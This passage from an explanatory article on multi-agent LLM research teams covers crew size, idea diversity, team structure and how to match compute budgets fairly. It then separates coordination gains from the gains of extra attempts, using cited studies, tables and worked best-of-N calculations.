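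Gao and colleagues also tried four crew sizes, with these results:

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG drug safety (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Protein binding (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Language-model training, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest crew never scored best, and on protein binding every increase in size lowered the score. On language-model training, the three smaller crews tied, though after different numbers of experiments (51, 38 and 71). Gao and colleagues advise running only enough experiment agents to keep the available GPUs busy, then using a small pilot to choose the number of analysts. Signs that a crew is too large include duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends, and growing message traffic with no new best script. If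 the queue holds only minor variations on one idea, the crew may need another analyst.

Adding GPUs also brought diminishing returns. An experiment took 9.7 minutes on average with one GPU, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, so four GPUs made the crew 2.18 times as fast. These figures roughly fit a split between about seven minutes of work that the GPUs can share and 2.6 minutes, mostly of model reasoning and file handling, that they can't. If that split held, no number of GPUs would make this crew four times as fast as it was with one. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the fixed part by letting each GPU start the next experiment in the queue as soon as it is free.

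### Why copies of one model have the same ideas

A larger group of agents can run out of distinct ideas if every agent runs on the same model. The copies were trained on the same text and the same human preferences, so they tend to start with the same few suggestions when given the same problem. Random sampling adds some variety, but each copy samples from the same distribution.

Discussion can narrow the range further. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 topics and write research proposals, 1,000 for each type of group. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. When experts judged which of two sets was more varied, the score matched their judgment 87% of the time. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying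 by the number of agents gives a rise from about 3.1 distinct ideas to 3.3.

The way a group was organised also affected how varied its proposals were. Groups of early-career researchers without a leader scored 8.08 for variety, while experts from different fields scored 4.65, and groups that followed a senior leader lost variety in nearly the same way. Chen and colleagues blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy, because senior researchers in a flat group were more varied than junior ones. Groups that mixed different models showed the same ranking, so adding a second model doesn't fully solve the problem. The experts' less varied proposals averaged 8.50 out of 10 for quality, higher than the junior groups' 7.88.

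*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. More agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each made the ideas more diverse. The effect of group size is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, in which the total also rose slightly, but the effect of personas is harder to reconcile with their finding that mixed experts performed poorly. Neither study carried out the proposals, so we can't tell from them which group's ideas would have worked.

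Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, measured both the variety of agents' ideas and the results. They analysed 11,000 runs on the MLE-bench competitions, which took 264,000 GPU hours and covered six models in two harnesses. Each agent began by drafting up to five solutions. The researchers noted which type of machine-learning model each draft planned to train, and calculated the Shannon entropy of those choices:

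H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of drafts that use a given type. H is 0 if every draft uses the same type, and 2 if the drafts divide evenly among four types.

Agents with higher entropy won more medals, but this alone shows little, because the stronger language models also produced more varied drafts, averaging 3.5 types in the first five drafts against 2.8 for the weaker models. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a single model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 competitions with ten runs each, and told some of the agents to come up with similar ideas. With those instructions, the share of competitions on which an agent tried no more than two types rose from 40% to 70%, and the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one harness and 8.4 in another.

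This is good evidence that sameness does harm, but part of the loss may have come from a difference in instructions. The normal agents were also told to start with a simple solution and move on to advanced ones, while the low-variety agents were not. Agents that do worse when told to repeat themselves also might not do better with more variety than usual. FML-bench's comparison of search programs found no significant link between the number of solution types and the final score. Still, too little variety seems the more likely problem for a group of identical agents. The simplest remedy is to give each agent a different direction at the start.

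### Delaying what agents read

Another remedy is to control when agents see each other's work. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu et al., 2026) describes a team of up to 16 agents that answers hard questions by searching documents. An orchestrator marks each task as isolated or collaborative. An agent on an isolated task can post findings to a shared board but cannot read the board until the task is over. Its findings still reach the rest of the team, but other agents' early guesses are less likely to steer its search.

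With a rule limiting when agents could read the board, a team using the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-27B answered 82.6% of 830 questions correctly. Without the rule, every agent could read the board at any time, and accuracy was 78.8%. When the first answer posted was wrong, the team kept it to the end in 22.3% of runs with the rule and 32.2% without it. The rule increased token use by only about 6%.

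It also widened the search. Ten agents in the team found 804 distinct passages between them, compared with 618 when they could always read the board and 362 for ten separate runs of a single agent. The separate runs presumably found the fewest mainly because they all began with the same question, while the orchestrator gave the team members different tasks. Each team member also found more than a lone agent. The isolation was incomplete, because the orchestrator's instructions for 14.8% of the isolated search tasks mentioned an answer already on the board.

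The team has no verifier to detect wrong answers to these questions during the search. In machine-learning research a bad idea usually shows up in the score, so the rule may help less there. But a verifier doesn't stop a team from settling on a decent idea and never trying a better one, which is roughly what happened when Shen and colleagues' workers spent round after round shrinking the same layers. A tester could easily adapt the rule by letting agents read the list of failures from the start but hiding the best script until each agent has run a few experiments of its own.

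### Flat, orchestrated or role-based teams

In a flat team, the agents read a shared forum or log and choose their own work. Gao and colleagues favour this for long projects because nobody knows at the start which directions will succeed, and early plans soon go out of date. A flat team also has no leader for the others to defer to. The drawback is the amount of reading. If each agent posts one message and reads everyone else's, ten agents do 90 readings and 1,000 agents do nearly a million.

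An orchestrated team needs far less reading, because each worker reports only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator can divide the problem, keep workers from duplicating each other and merge what they find. This suits work that splits into clear parts. But the whole team depends on the orchestrator's judgment, so if it misunderstands the problem, it will misdirect every worker. With enough workers, it may also receive more reports than it can use. Yoon and colleagues reduce the first risk by having other agents check an answer before the orchestrator can submit it. Without those checks, accuracy fell by 5.9 points, but the team used less than a quarter as many tokens.

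Either kind of team can also have roles. AutoScientists separates analysts from experiment agents so that the analysts can fill the queue while the GPUs are busy. Without the analysts, its score on hERG fell from 0.867 to 0.738. The evidence is weaker for roles that consist only of a title in the prompt. Calling one copy of a model an optimisation expert doesn't teach it anything about optimisers, but it may lead the copy to consider changes it would otherwise have skipped. A tester can check whether the titles help by deleting them and running the same team again.

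## Counting and matching the budget

A tester who compares groups of agents at "equal compute" has to say which resource is equal, because agents use several resources at once and different groups use them in different proportions. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six for a tester to record: thinking tokens (which the model generates while it reasons, before answering), total tokens, dollars, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to tools and verifiers. Differently organised groups can't match on all six, so the tester should choose which to match before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to try several and report the one on which the team wins.

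For research agents, a slightly different list is more useful:

| Resource | What the tester counts | Question that a match answers | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | Text that the models read and generate | Does the team get more from the same amount of model work? | Elapsed time, price |
| Dollars | The bill for models and machines | Which arrangement is better value? | Tokens, if one side's are cheaper |
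| Agent-hours | Agents multiplied by the hours each one runs | Do more agents achieve as much as more time? | Tokens, if some agents wait a lot |
| GPU time | Hours for which experiments occupy GPUs | Which side learns more from the same hardware? | Number of experiments, if one side's are shorter |
| Experiments | Completed trials | Which side picks better experiments? | Tokens spent on planning each trial |
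| Verifier calls | Scored submissions | Which side makes better use of feedback? | Private tests before submission |
| Elapsed time | Hours from start to finish | Which side gets further by a deadline? | Nearly everything else |

Gao and colleagues' nine-agent group, for example, ran about as many experiments as its single rival but used more tokens. Ranking the same runs by tokens and by time can even give opposite orders. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) analyses a contest in which single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but the multi-agent runs took the longest. The two kinds of run had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which arrangement is more efficient.

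### One ledger, three comparisons

Suppose that 100 agents work for 12 hours. That is 1,200 agent-hours, which one agent would need 50 days to use. The team shares 20 GPUs, and because its members sometimes have to wait for one, each generates 60,000 tokens an hour. An agent working alone doesn't have to wait, and generates 90,000. There are then three obvious ways to set the single agent's budget:

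| | Team of 100 | One agent, equal elapsed time | One agent, equal agent-hours | One agent, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 12 hours | 12 hours | 50 days | 33 days |
| Agent-hours | 1,200 | 12 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Tokens generated | 72 million | 1.1 million | 108 million | 72 million |
| GPU-hours, if it keeps all 20 GPUs | 240 | 240 | 24,000 | 16,000 |

At equal elapsed time, the single agent generates 1.5% as many tokens as the team. The team is very likely to win, but a company with a deadline may still want to know by how much. At equal agent-hours, the single agent has 50% more tokens than the team, and at equal tokens it has a third fewer agent-hours. In both cases, the single agent would also have far more GPU time than the team, unless the tester caps that separately at 240 hours. If the single agent matches the team's result with equal tokens and GPU time, the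 team's only advantage was speed.

Few testers will wait 33 days for one run, let alone repeat it. For a group this large, the practical control is 100 agents that have no contact with each other and share the same 20 GPUs for the same 12 hours. This matches the group's elapsed time, agent-hours and GPU time, and probably comes close to matching its token use.

The budgets don't have to match exactly, but which side may have more depends on the claim being tested. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a team shows a gain over a control only if the control had at least as much of the matched resource. To rule out a gain, the tester needs a control that did as well as the team with no more of the resource. The result is inconclusive if the team wins with more tokens or loses to a control that had more.

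### Avalon-M1 at matched tokens

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained to work in an orchestrated team, which the paper calls an organisation. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same model and share files and a message board. In November the researchers reported results for the trained model as an organisation and in three other arrangements. The first was a single agent. The second, extended thinking, was a single agent that had to generate as many tokens as the organisation before it could submit an answer; the harness rejected earlier attempts and prompted it to keep improving. The third was eight agents that worked without contact, followed by a selector. The selector was another copy of the model, which read all eight answers and logs and submitted one.

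These are the scores, in per cent, on four of the benchmarks and on average:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation | Extended thinking | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard searches) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
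| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, extended thinking recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. This subset favours the organisation because it excludes the three benchmarks where the organisation did worse than one agent. Over all 14, extended thinking recovered about nine tenths of the gain. A tester who compared the organisation only with an ordinary single agent would have credited teamwork with a gain that came mostly from generating more text.

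The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The organisation did best on JobBench, where agents can divide the work. Independent agents did best on BrowseComp-Internal, where one of eight attempts often finds the answer and the selector can recognise it. Smaller gaps are less reliable because most of the benchmarks had only one run per task. For example, extended thinking led the organisation by 5.9 points on a set of 51 coding problems, a difference of three problems.

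The independent agents matched the organisation's number of specialists but not its token count. On 11 of the 12 benchmarks that Zarov and colleagues timed, the organisation generated four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent. Eight independent agents should generate about eight times as many, plus any the selector adds, so this control probably had the larger token budget. The organisation's lead of less than a point is therefore a little more favourable to it than it looks, though still small.

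The arrangements differed much more in speed. Extended thinking took about three times as long as the organisation on average. On the mathematical proofs, for instance, it took 132 minutes per problem, while the organisation took 48. The independent agents took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation, because the selector can't start reading until all eight have finished.

Zarov and colleagues also tried matching elapsed time. On a set of research questions, they gave an earlier version of the model 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to gather material, either as one agent or as an organisation. The organisation did worse than the single agent only at three minutes, when it presumably spent much of its time hiring and planning. The limit did not cover writing the report, for which the chief executive had unlimited time.

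On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with two and four hires passed the single agent after about 0.4 hours. They finished at 19.2% and 19.8%, against 18.5% for the single agent. The organisation with eight hires finished at 18.1%, even though it presumably generated far more tokens than the single agent in the same time. These differences are small, so the extra agents seem to have helped very little on these tasks.

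### What derived latency assumes

The times in the Avalon-M1 comparison are mostly not readings from a clock. On a shared cluster, a run can take longer just because other jobs are ahead of it in the queue. Zarov and colleagues therefore calculated a "derived latency" from the log of each run, following a method that Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 5.5:

1. Each agent has its own clock, which advances by one second for every 15,000 new tokens the agent reads and every 50 it generates. Text already in its context counts once, unless the harness replaces it with a summary.
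2. Tool calls add the time they actually took. If several read-only tools run at once, the overlap counts once.
3. Waiting for a message adds nothing in itself.
4. A new agent's clock starts at the chief executive's current time. When an agent receives a message, its clock moves forward to the time on the sender's clock, if that is later.
5. The latency of the task is the latest time on any agent's clock.

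Suppose the chief executive generates 5,000 tokens of planning in 100 seconds, then hires two specialists who work in parallel. One generates 30,000 tokens in 600 seconds, and the other generates 15,000 and finishes sooner. The chief executive then spends 100 seconds generating a 5,000-token answer. Excluding tool and reading time, the derived latency is 800 seconds. A single agent generating the same 55,000 tokens in sequence would take 1,100 seconds.

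The calculation assumes that an agent always generates 50 tokens a second, however many agents are running. On Zarov and colleagues' servers, the speed varied between 37 and 74 tokens a second, depending on the load. Derived latency is therefore a fair estimate for a developer with plenty of spare hardware. When the number of machines is fixed, agents slow each other down, and the assumption becomes less realistic as the group grows. An organisation of nine may lose little of its speed advantage this way, but a group of 1,000 could lose most of it.

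The threefold figure also depends on how extended thinking works. The harness made that agent continue until it had spent the organisation's tokens, even if it already had its best answer. Zarov and colleagues therefore measured how long the agent took to spend the budget, which may be longer than it took to reach the score. A tester could measure the two times separately by saving the agent's answer at regular intervals and scoring the saved answers afterwards.

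### Costs that are easy to miss

GPUs are another resource that agents share. If 100 agents share 20 GPUs, the time they spend in the queue counts toward a total measured in agent-hours but not one measured in tokens.

Token totals are hard to interpret because the harness sends the model the whole context again each time an agent takes a step. An agent with a context of 100,000 tokens that takes 200 steps nominally processes 20 million tokens, though nearly all of them are repeats. Model providers cache repeated text, meaning that they store the results of processing it, and usually charge less for it. The same run can therefore appear to use many tokens or few, depending on whether the tester counts cached tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends logging cached tokens separately.

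Even new tokens take different amounts of time to process. At the rates in the Avalon-M1 calculation, a model reads 300 tokens in the time it takes to generate one. A budget in total tokens counts read and generated tokens equally, which puts teams at a disadvantage because their members read so much of each other's work.

The unit used to match budgets may help to explain two results that seem to conflict. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) matched methods by estimated computing time, including the time to move the model's weights out of GPU memory. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, debate, in which agents revise their answers after reading each other's, beat a simple vote over independent answers by 1.3 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched total tokens on the same benchmark and found that debate scored 1.5 points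 below the vote. The unit may not be the whole explanation, since each of Wunderlich and colleagues' scores has a margin of error of about three points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for what messages cost. Suppose K agents answer a question in T rounds, and from the second round on, each one reads the others' previous answers. The debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

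separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt and the prompt makes up the rest. If prompt and answer are equally long, r is ½, and five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. A tester who compares them with a vote over five answers has given the debate four times the budget. For 100 agents, two rounds cost as much as 5,150 separate answers.

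Messages also take up time and context. In long training tasks, Avalon-M1's organisations spent 12% of their working time on coordination when they had one specialist and 30% when they had eight. Each agent could hold about 131,000 tokens, and when it came close to that limit, the harness replaced the older part of its context with a summary. Heavy message traffic makes this happen sooner, and the summary may leave out details of the agent's own experiments. Zarov and colleagues let agents choose whether to receive each channel's posts in full, as snippets or not at all.

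Testers usually don't record the work of preparing a team. If a tester spends two weeks improving the team's prompts and ten minutes on the single agent's, the comparison partly measures the tester's effort. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to correct for prompt length, one part of this imbalance. The researchers gave a single agent a fuller role description, an instruction to use a scratchpad and three worked examples to bring its token use close to the team's.

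The extra tokens raised its accuracy by at most one point, and it remained 6.5 points below the team. This suggests that longer prompts did not cause the team's lead. But the evaluation had only 40 cases, and the researchers reported the result as inconclusive under a rule they had set in advance.

Training can favour one side in the same way. About 90% of the tokens in Avalon-M1's reinforcement learning came from multi-agent runs, and Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single-agent version for comparison. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which started from the same base model but had no training in this harness, scored lower as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. An organisation's result therefore depends on the model's training as well as the number of agents.

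Failed runs use up budget too. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reran every attempt in which one call to the model lasted more than 90 minutes, and left the originals out of their data. That makes sense when measuring what a model can do, because a stalled server has nothing to do with the model's ability. When comparing budgets, however, the tester should count failed attempts against the side that made them. A large team makes more calls than a single agent, so it has more chances to fail. If the tester replaces those failures without counting them, the team gets a larger budget than the records show.

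Testers sometimes cannot find out how many tokens a model used. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched the number of thinking tokens requested because the counts returned by the model's provider were unreliable. Requests are easy to control and reproduce, but models may not use all the tokens they are allowed, so two systems with the same allowance may use quite different amounts. With a single agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising the request from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raised one count of the tokens used only from 535 to 1,267.

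### One long run or ten short ones

A fixed number of tokens can pay for one long attempt or several short ones. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the two on five benchmarks, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Their token budgets included everything the model read and generated. They counted ten short attempts as a success if at least one of them succeeded. The table gives success rates at the largest budget they tested, averaged over the models:

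| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
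| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget helps only once each attempt has enough tokens to make real progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers from knowledge and reasoning, ten attempts began to beat one long run once each attempt had about 22,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model has to explore and change a body of code, each attempt needed at least 2.3 million. Research tasks are presumably more like SWE-Bench Pro. If a tester divides a small budget among 100 agents, the group may do badly only because no agent had enough tokens to finish an experiment.

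On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, even at the largest budget. That result rests on 12 problems, and six models are limited evidence of a trend. But the direction makes sense, because a model that can correct its own mistakes gains less from starting again. If the trend has continued since March, a single long run compares better with a group than the averages in the table suggest.

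Two features of the method favour the short runs. First, it counts ten short runs as a success if any one of them succeeds, which assumes that someone can tell which one did. A verifier can do that for a proof or a program with a complete test suite, but for a medical answer a group would have to choose among the attempts and might choose wrongly. Second, the long runs often stopped before using all their tokens, so the two sides had equal budgets but unequal use. When the models received no feedback on whether their answers were right, 94% of runs on FrontierMath ended because the model kept repeating an answer.

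### What to report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets and describing how the agents could use them. For a comparison between groups, a reader needs the following:

1. The resource that the tester matched, the amount, and confirmation that the choice came before the results.
2. What each side used of every other resource in the first table. Where a figure is missing, say so, because a reader may otherwise assume that the two sides were equal.
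3. Whether the matched amount was an allowance or what the agents actually spent.
4. Separate totals for new input, cached input, thinking and other output tokens, with the prices if the comparison is in dollars.
5. The number and type of GPUs, how the agents shared them, and how long experiments waited in the queue.
6. Whether elapsed time came from a clock or a calculation. For a calculation, give the assumed speeds.
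7. The tokens and time that the team spent on messages, and the cost of any selector.
8. The effort that went into each side's prompts and harness, including trial runs, and any training for one arrangement in particular.
9. Every failed, stopped or repeated run, with its cost and the rule for replacing it.
10. Scores at several budgets, for example a quarter, half and all of the full amount, since the ranking may change between them.

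## Telling teamwork from extra attempts

A team can beat a single agent without any teamwork. Suppose ten agents try to speed up the same script and never exchange a message. If the tester keeps the fastest of their ten scripts, it will usually beat what one agent produces, because some attempts go better than others. A team of ten also makes ten attempts, so its lead over one agent includes the gain from extra attempts. The rest is coordination gain, the amount by which the team outscores the best of the same number of independent agents on the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly divides a team's lead into a part from sampling and a part from coordination.

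### The expected best of N runs

To measure the part that comes from extra attempts, a tester needs the expected best of N: the average, over many repetitions, of the highest score among N independent runs. Running N agents once and noting the top score gives only a single, noisy estimate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, get more out of the same runs. They take a pool of L runs, form every possible subset of N, note the best score in each subset, and average those scores. If v₁ is the lowest score in the pool and v_L the highest, the result is

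expected best of N = Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(L, N), summed from i = N to i = L

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score vᵢ is the best in a subset whenever the other N − 1 members come from the i − 1 runs below it, and the formula counts those subsets.

If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best of one run is the mean, 5.4. Of the ten possible pairs, the 9 is the better score in four, the 7 in three, the 5 in two and the 4 in one, so the expected best of two runs is (36 + 21 + 10 + 4) / 10 = 7.1. For three runs it is 8.0, and for all five it is 9.

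The last figure is much less reliable than the others. There is only one subset of five, so there is nothing to average, and if the 9 was a fluke, so is the estimate. The pool should be several times larger than N.

When a task has no scores, only success or failure, the same calculation gives the chance that at least one of N runs succeeds. If s of the L runs succeeded, that chance is 1 − C(L − s, N) / C(L, N). With two successes in ten runs, a set of three has a 53% chance of containing at least one success. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare a team of k agents with the best of k independent ones.

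### Predicting the best from a mean and a spread

Testers often have to plan a comparison before they can afford a large pool. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows slowly:

| N | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
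|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(N) | 0 | 0.564 | 1.539 | 1.868 | 2.508 | 2.746 |

Going from one agent to ten raises the expected best score by about one and a half standard deviations. Going from 100 to 200 raises it by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, even though it adds 100 agents instead of nine. Textbooks often approximate the expected best score as √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, but this is too high for groups of these sizes (it gives 3.035 for N = 100).

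A team of k agents counts as one run, so B agents can form B/k teams and make B/k runs. The expected best score among those teams is μₖ + σₖ × a(B/k), where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of a team's score.

One of Wang and colleagues' tasks, Graph Node Classification, shows how this works. The agents write a program that assigns each node of a network to a category, and the score runs from 0 to 100. One agent scores 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averages 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. For a budget of 100 agents, the model predicts:

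- best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.508 = 81.7
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.539 = 92.1

The predicted lead for the teams is 12.7%, and the measured lead was about 17% (95.1 against 81.5). Under the model, ten teams with the same spread would have needed an average of only 68.6 to match the 100 agents.

On the same task, comparing a team with a single agent would exaggerate the benefit of teamwork. An average team of ten beat an average agent by 26.9 points. But the expected best score among ten independent agents was 69.1, which is 17.0 points above the average agent, so 17.0 of the 26.9 points came from making ten attempts and the other 9.9 came from coordination.

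The model can also wrongly predict whether single agents or teams will score higher. In Ad Placement Optimization, agents write a program that places rectangular advertisements on a grid. One agent averages 62.0 with a standard deviation of 17.9, and a team averages 74.3 with a standard deviation of 1.8. From these figures, the model predicts 106.9 for the best of 100 agents, which is impossible because the maximum score is 100. It predicts 77.1 for the best of ten teams, which is 28% lower. The best agent actually scored 77.3, and the best team scored 77.8.

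The error comes from a long tail of failed runs, which makes σ large. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the model also predicts equally extreme successes, which never happened. Wang and colleagues checked the model on 11 other tasks, and it gets the sign of the lead wrong on two of them. On a GPU programming task called KDA Chunk Forward, it gets the sign right but predicts a lead of 0.8%, when the measured lead was 39.8%. Individual agents' scores on that task clustered just below a ceiling of about 12, whereas a bell curve has no ceiling. The model is good enough for deciding how many agents to run, but the reported result should come from averaging over subsets.

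### Ten teams of ten against a hundred agents

Wang and colleagues' study, from November 2026, is the fullest comparison of its kind. It used more than 8,000 agent runs and about 95,000 agent-hours. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small one that the researchers ran on their own GPUs, in OpenAI's Codex harness. Each agent had its own sandbox and worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task. Each of the 12 tasks had about 100 independent runs and ten flat teams of ten agents.

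Team members got the same instructions as the independent agents, plus a note asking them to post clear successes and failures on a forum, with the exact change and the score. The note also asked them to look at the list of titles before starting an experiment. Reading and posting were optional. Each agent had its own verifier, with a dedicated GPU on the tasks that needed one, so teammates did not slow each other down.

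Higher is better on every task:

| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabic Gravity Inversion (geophysics) | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Borden Source Inversion (groundwater) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph Node Classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Carleson Formalization (Lean proofs) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
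| MoE Load Balance (running large models) | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Active Learning | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Browser Exploit (security) | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (GPU kernel) | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (GPU kernel) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| SwinMLP (GPU kernel) | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Multiscale Cantilever (structural design) | 11.06 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

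One team beat the best of ten independent agents on eight tasks, and ten teams beat the best of 100 agents on ten tasks. The teams' average lead was 10% with ten agents and 27% with 100, but both averages depend heavily on Carleson Formalization, a task in which agents fill gaps in a long Lean project with proofs. Without that task, the average lead is about 3% with ten agents and 12% with 100. The Carleson scores also fall into two clusters, so the task's average depends a good deal on how many of the ten teams landed in the upper cluster.

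The table's last column has the same weakness as the 9 in the small example. Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 teams per task, so the "expected" best of 10 is essentially the top score in the pool. The comparison at half the budget is steadier because it averages over hundreds of subsets of five teams. In that comparison, the teams led on 11 of the 12 tasks.

Teams and independent agents had equal agent-hours, but team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens, depending on the task, partly because reading a forum takes tokens. The extra tokens probably don't explain the results. On Graph Node Classification, under the normal model, the best of 200 independent agents would score only 84.5, well below the ten teams' 95.1.

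Teams did worst on Kimi-Linear Decode. Agents had to write a GPU program under strict rules, and none had a valid one until several hours in. A forum is little help when agents have only failures to post, though one might expect a list of failures to be useful.

### Larger teams, managers and longer sessions

On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also put up to 100 agents into a single team. Scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that had never communicated.

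Part of the reason is that a team of 100 is a single draw, so it gains nothing from the spread between runs (a(1) is 0). It can win only if its average is higher than the best of ten smaller teams. Copying may explain the rest. In one nine-agent run on the groundwater task, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best answer within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good result quickly within a small team while the other teams keep looking elsewhere, but when all the agents are in one team, nobody is left to look elsewhere.

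The evidence that size itself does the harm is weak, however. Teams of 64 and 100 had at most two runs each, and their forum index, unlike that of the smaller teams, showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts. The best team size also varied. On Graph Node Classification, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, while twenty teams of five reached only 77.6. That is less than a single team of ten scored on average, which team size alone can hardly explain.

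In the orchestrated version, a manager agent assigned work to nine others. On Borden Source Inversion, Graph Node Classification and KDA Chunk Forward, orchestrated teams scored below both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Workers lost time waiting for instructions and could learn of each other's discoveries only through the manager.

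This is evidence against having this small model manage nine copies of itself, and weaker evidence against orchestration in general. Avalon-M1, which was trained for the job, had a slightly higher average as an organisation than as eight independent agents. The flat teams rarely produced a manager on their own. One agent gave most of the instructions from start to finish in only five of 707 runs, and the one such team that Wang and colleagues examined closely finished fourth out of ten teams of its size.

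Instead of adding a second agent, a tester could let the first one work twice as long. On Graph Node Classification, the agents' average rose by only 0.7 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth. A team of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, compared with 52.7 for one agent after 12 hours, which is the same total agent time. But the better of two independent agents scored 57.6 after six hours, so the whole gain came from the second attempt, not from teamwork. These figures are from one task, and the six-hour scores come from agents that expected to have 12 hours, so agents with a real six-hour deadline might have done better.

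Wang and colleagues then tested whether teams of Qwen agents, a cheaper model, could compete with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the same money. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. On the Carleson proofs, for example, eight teams scored 52.0 and five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. But the researchers priced GPT-5.6 Sol by tokens and Qwen by GPU time. When they priced both by tokens, the best Qwen arrangement matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight tasks.

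Teams helped less when each member was stronger. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led clearly at every budget on two of eight tasks. On SwinMLP, their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. Three tasks were ties. Independent agents led on the browser task, until both sides reached the maximum, and on the Carleson task, where teams had gained the most with Qwen. A coordination gain measured with one model may therefore disappear with the next model.

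Wang and colleagues used the same harness throughout and had a verifier for every task. Without a verifier, choosing the best of ten teams would be a separate problem.

### Five arms on one budget

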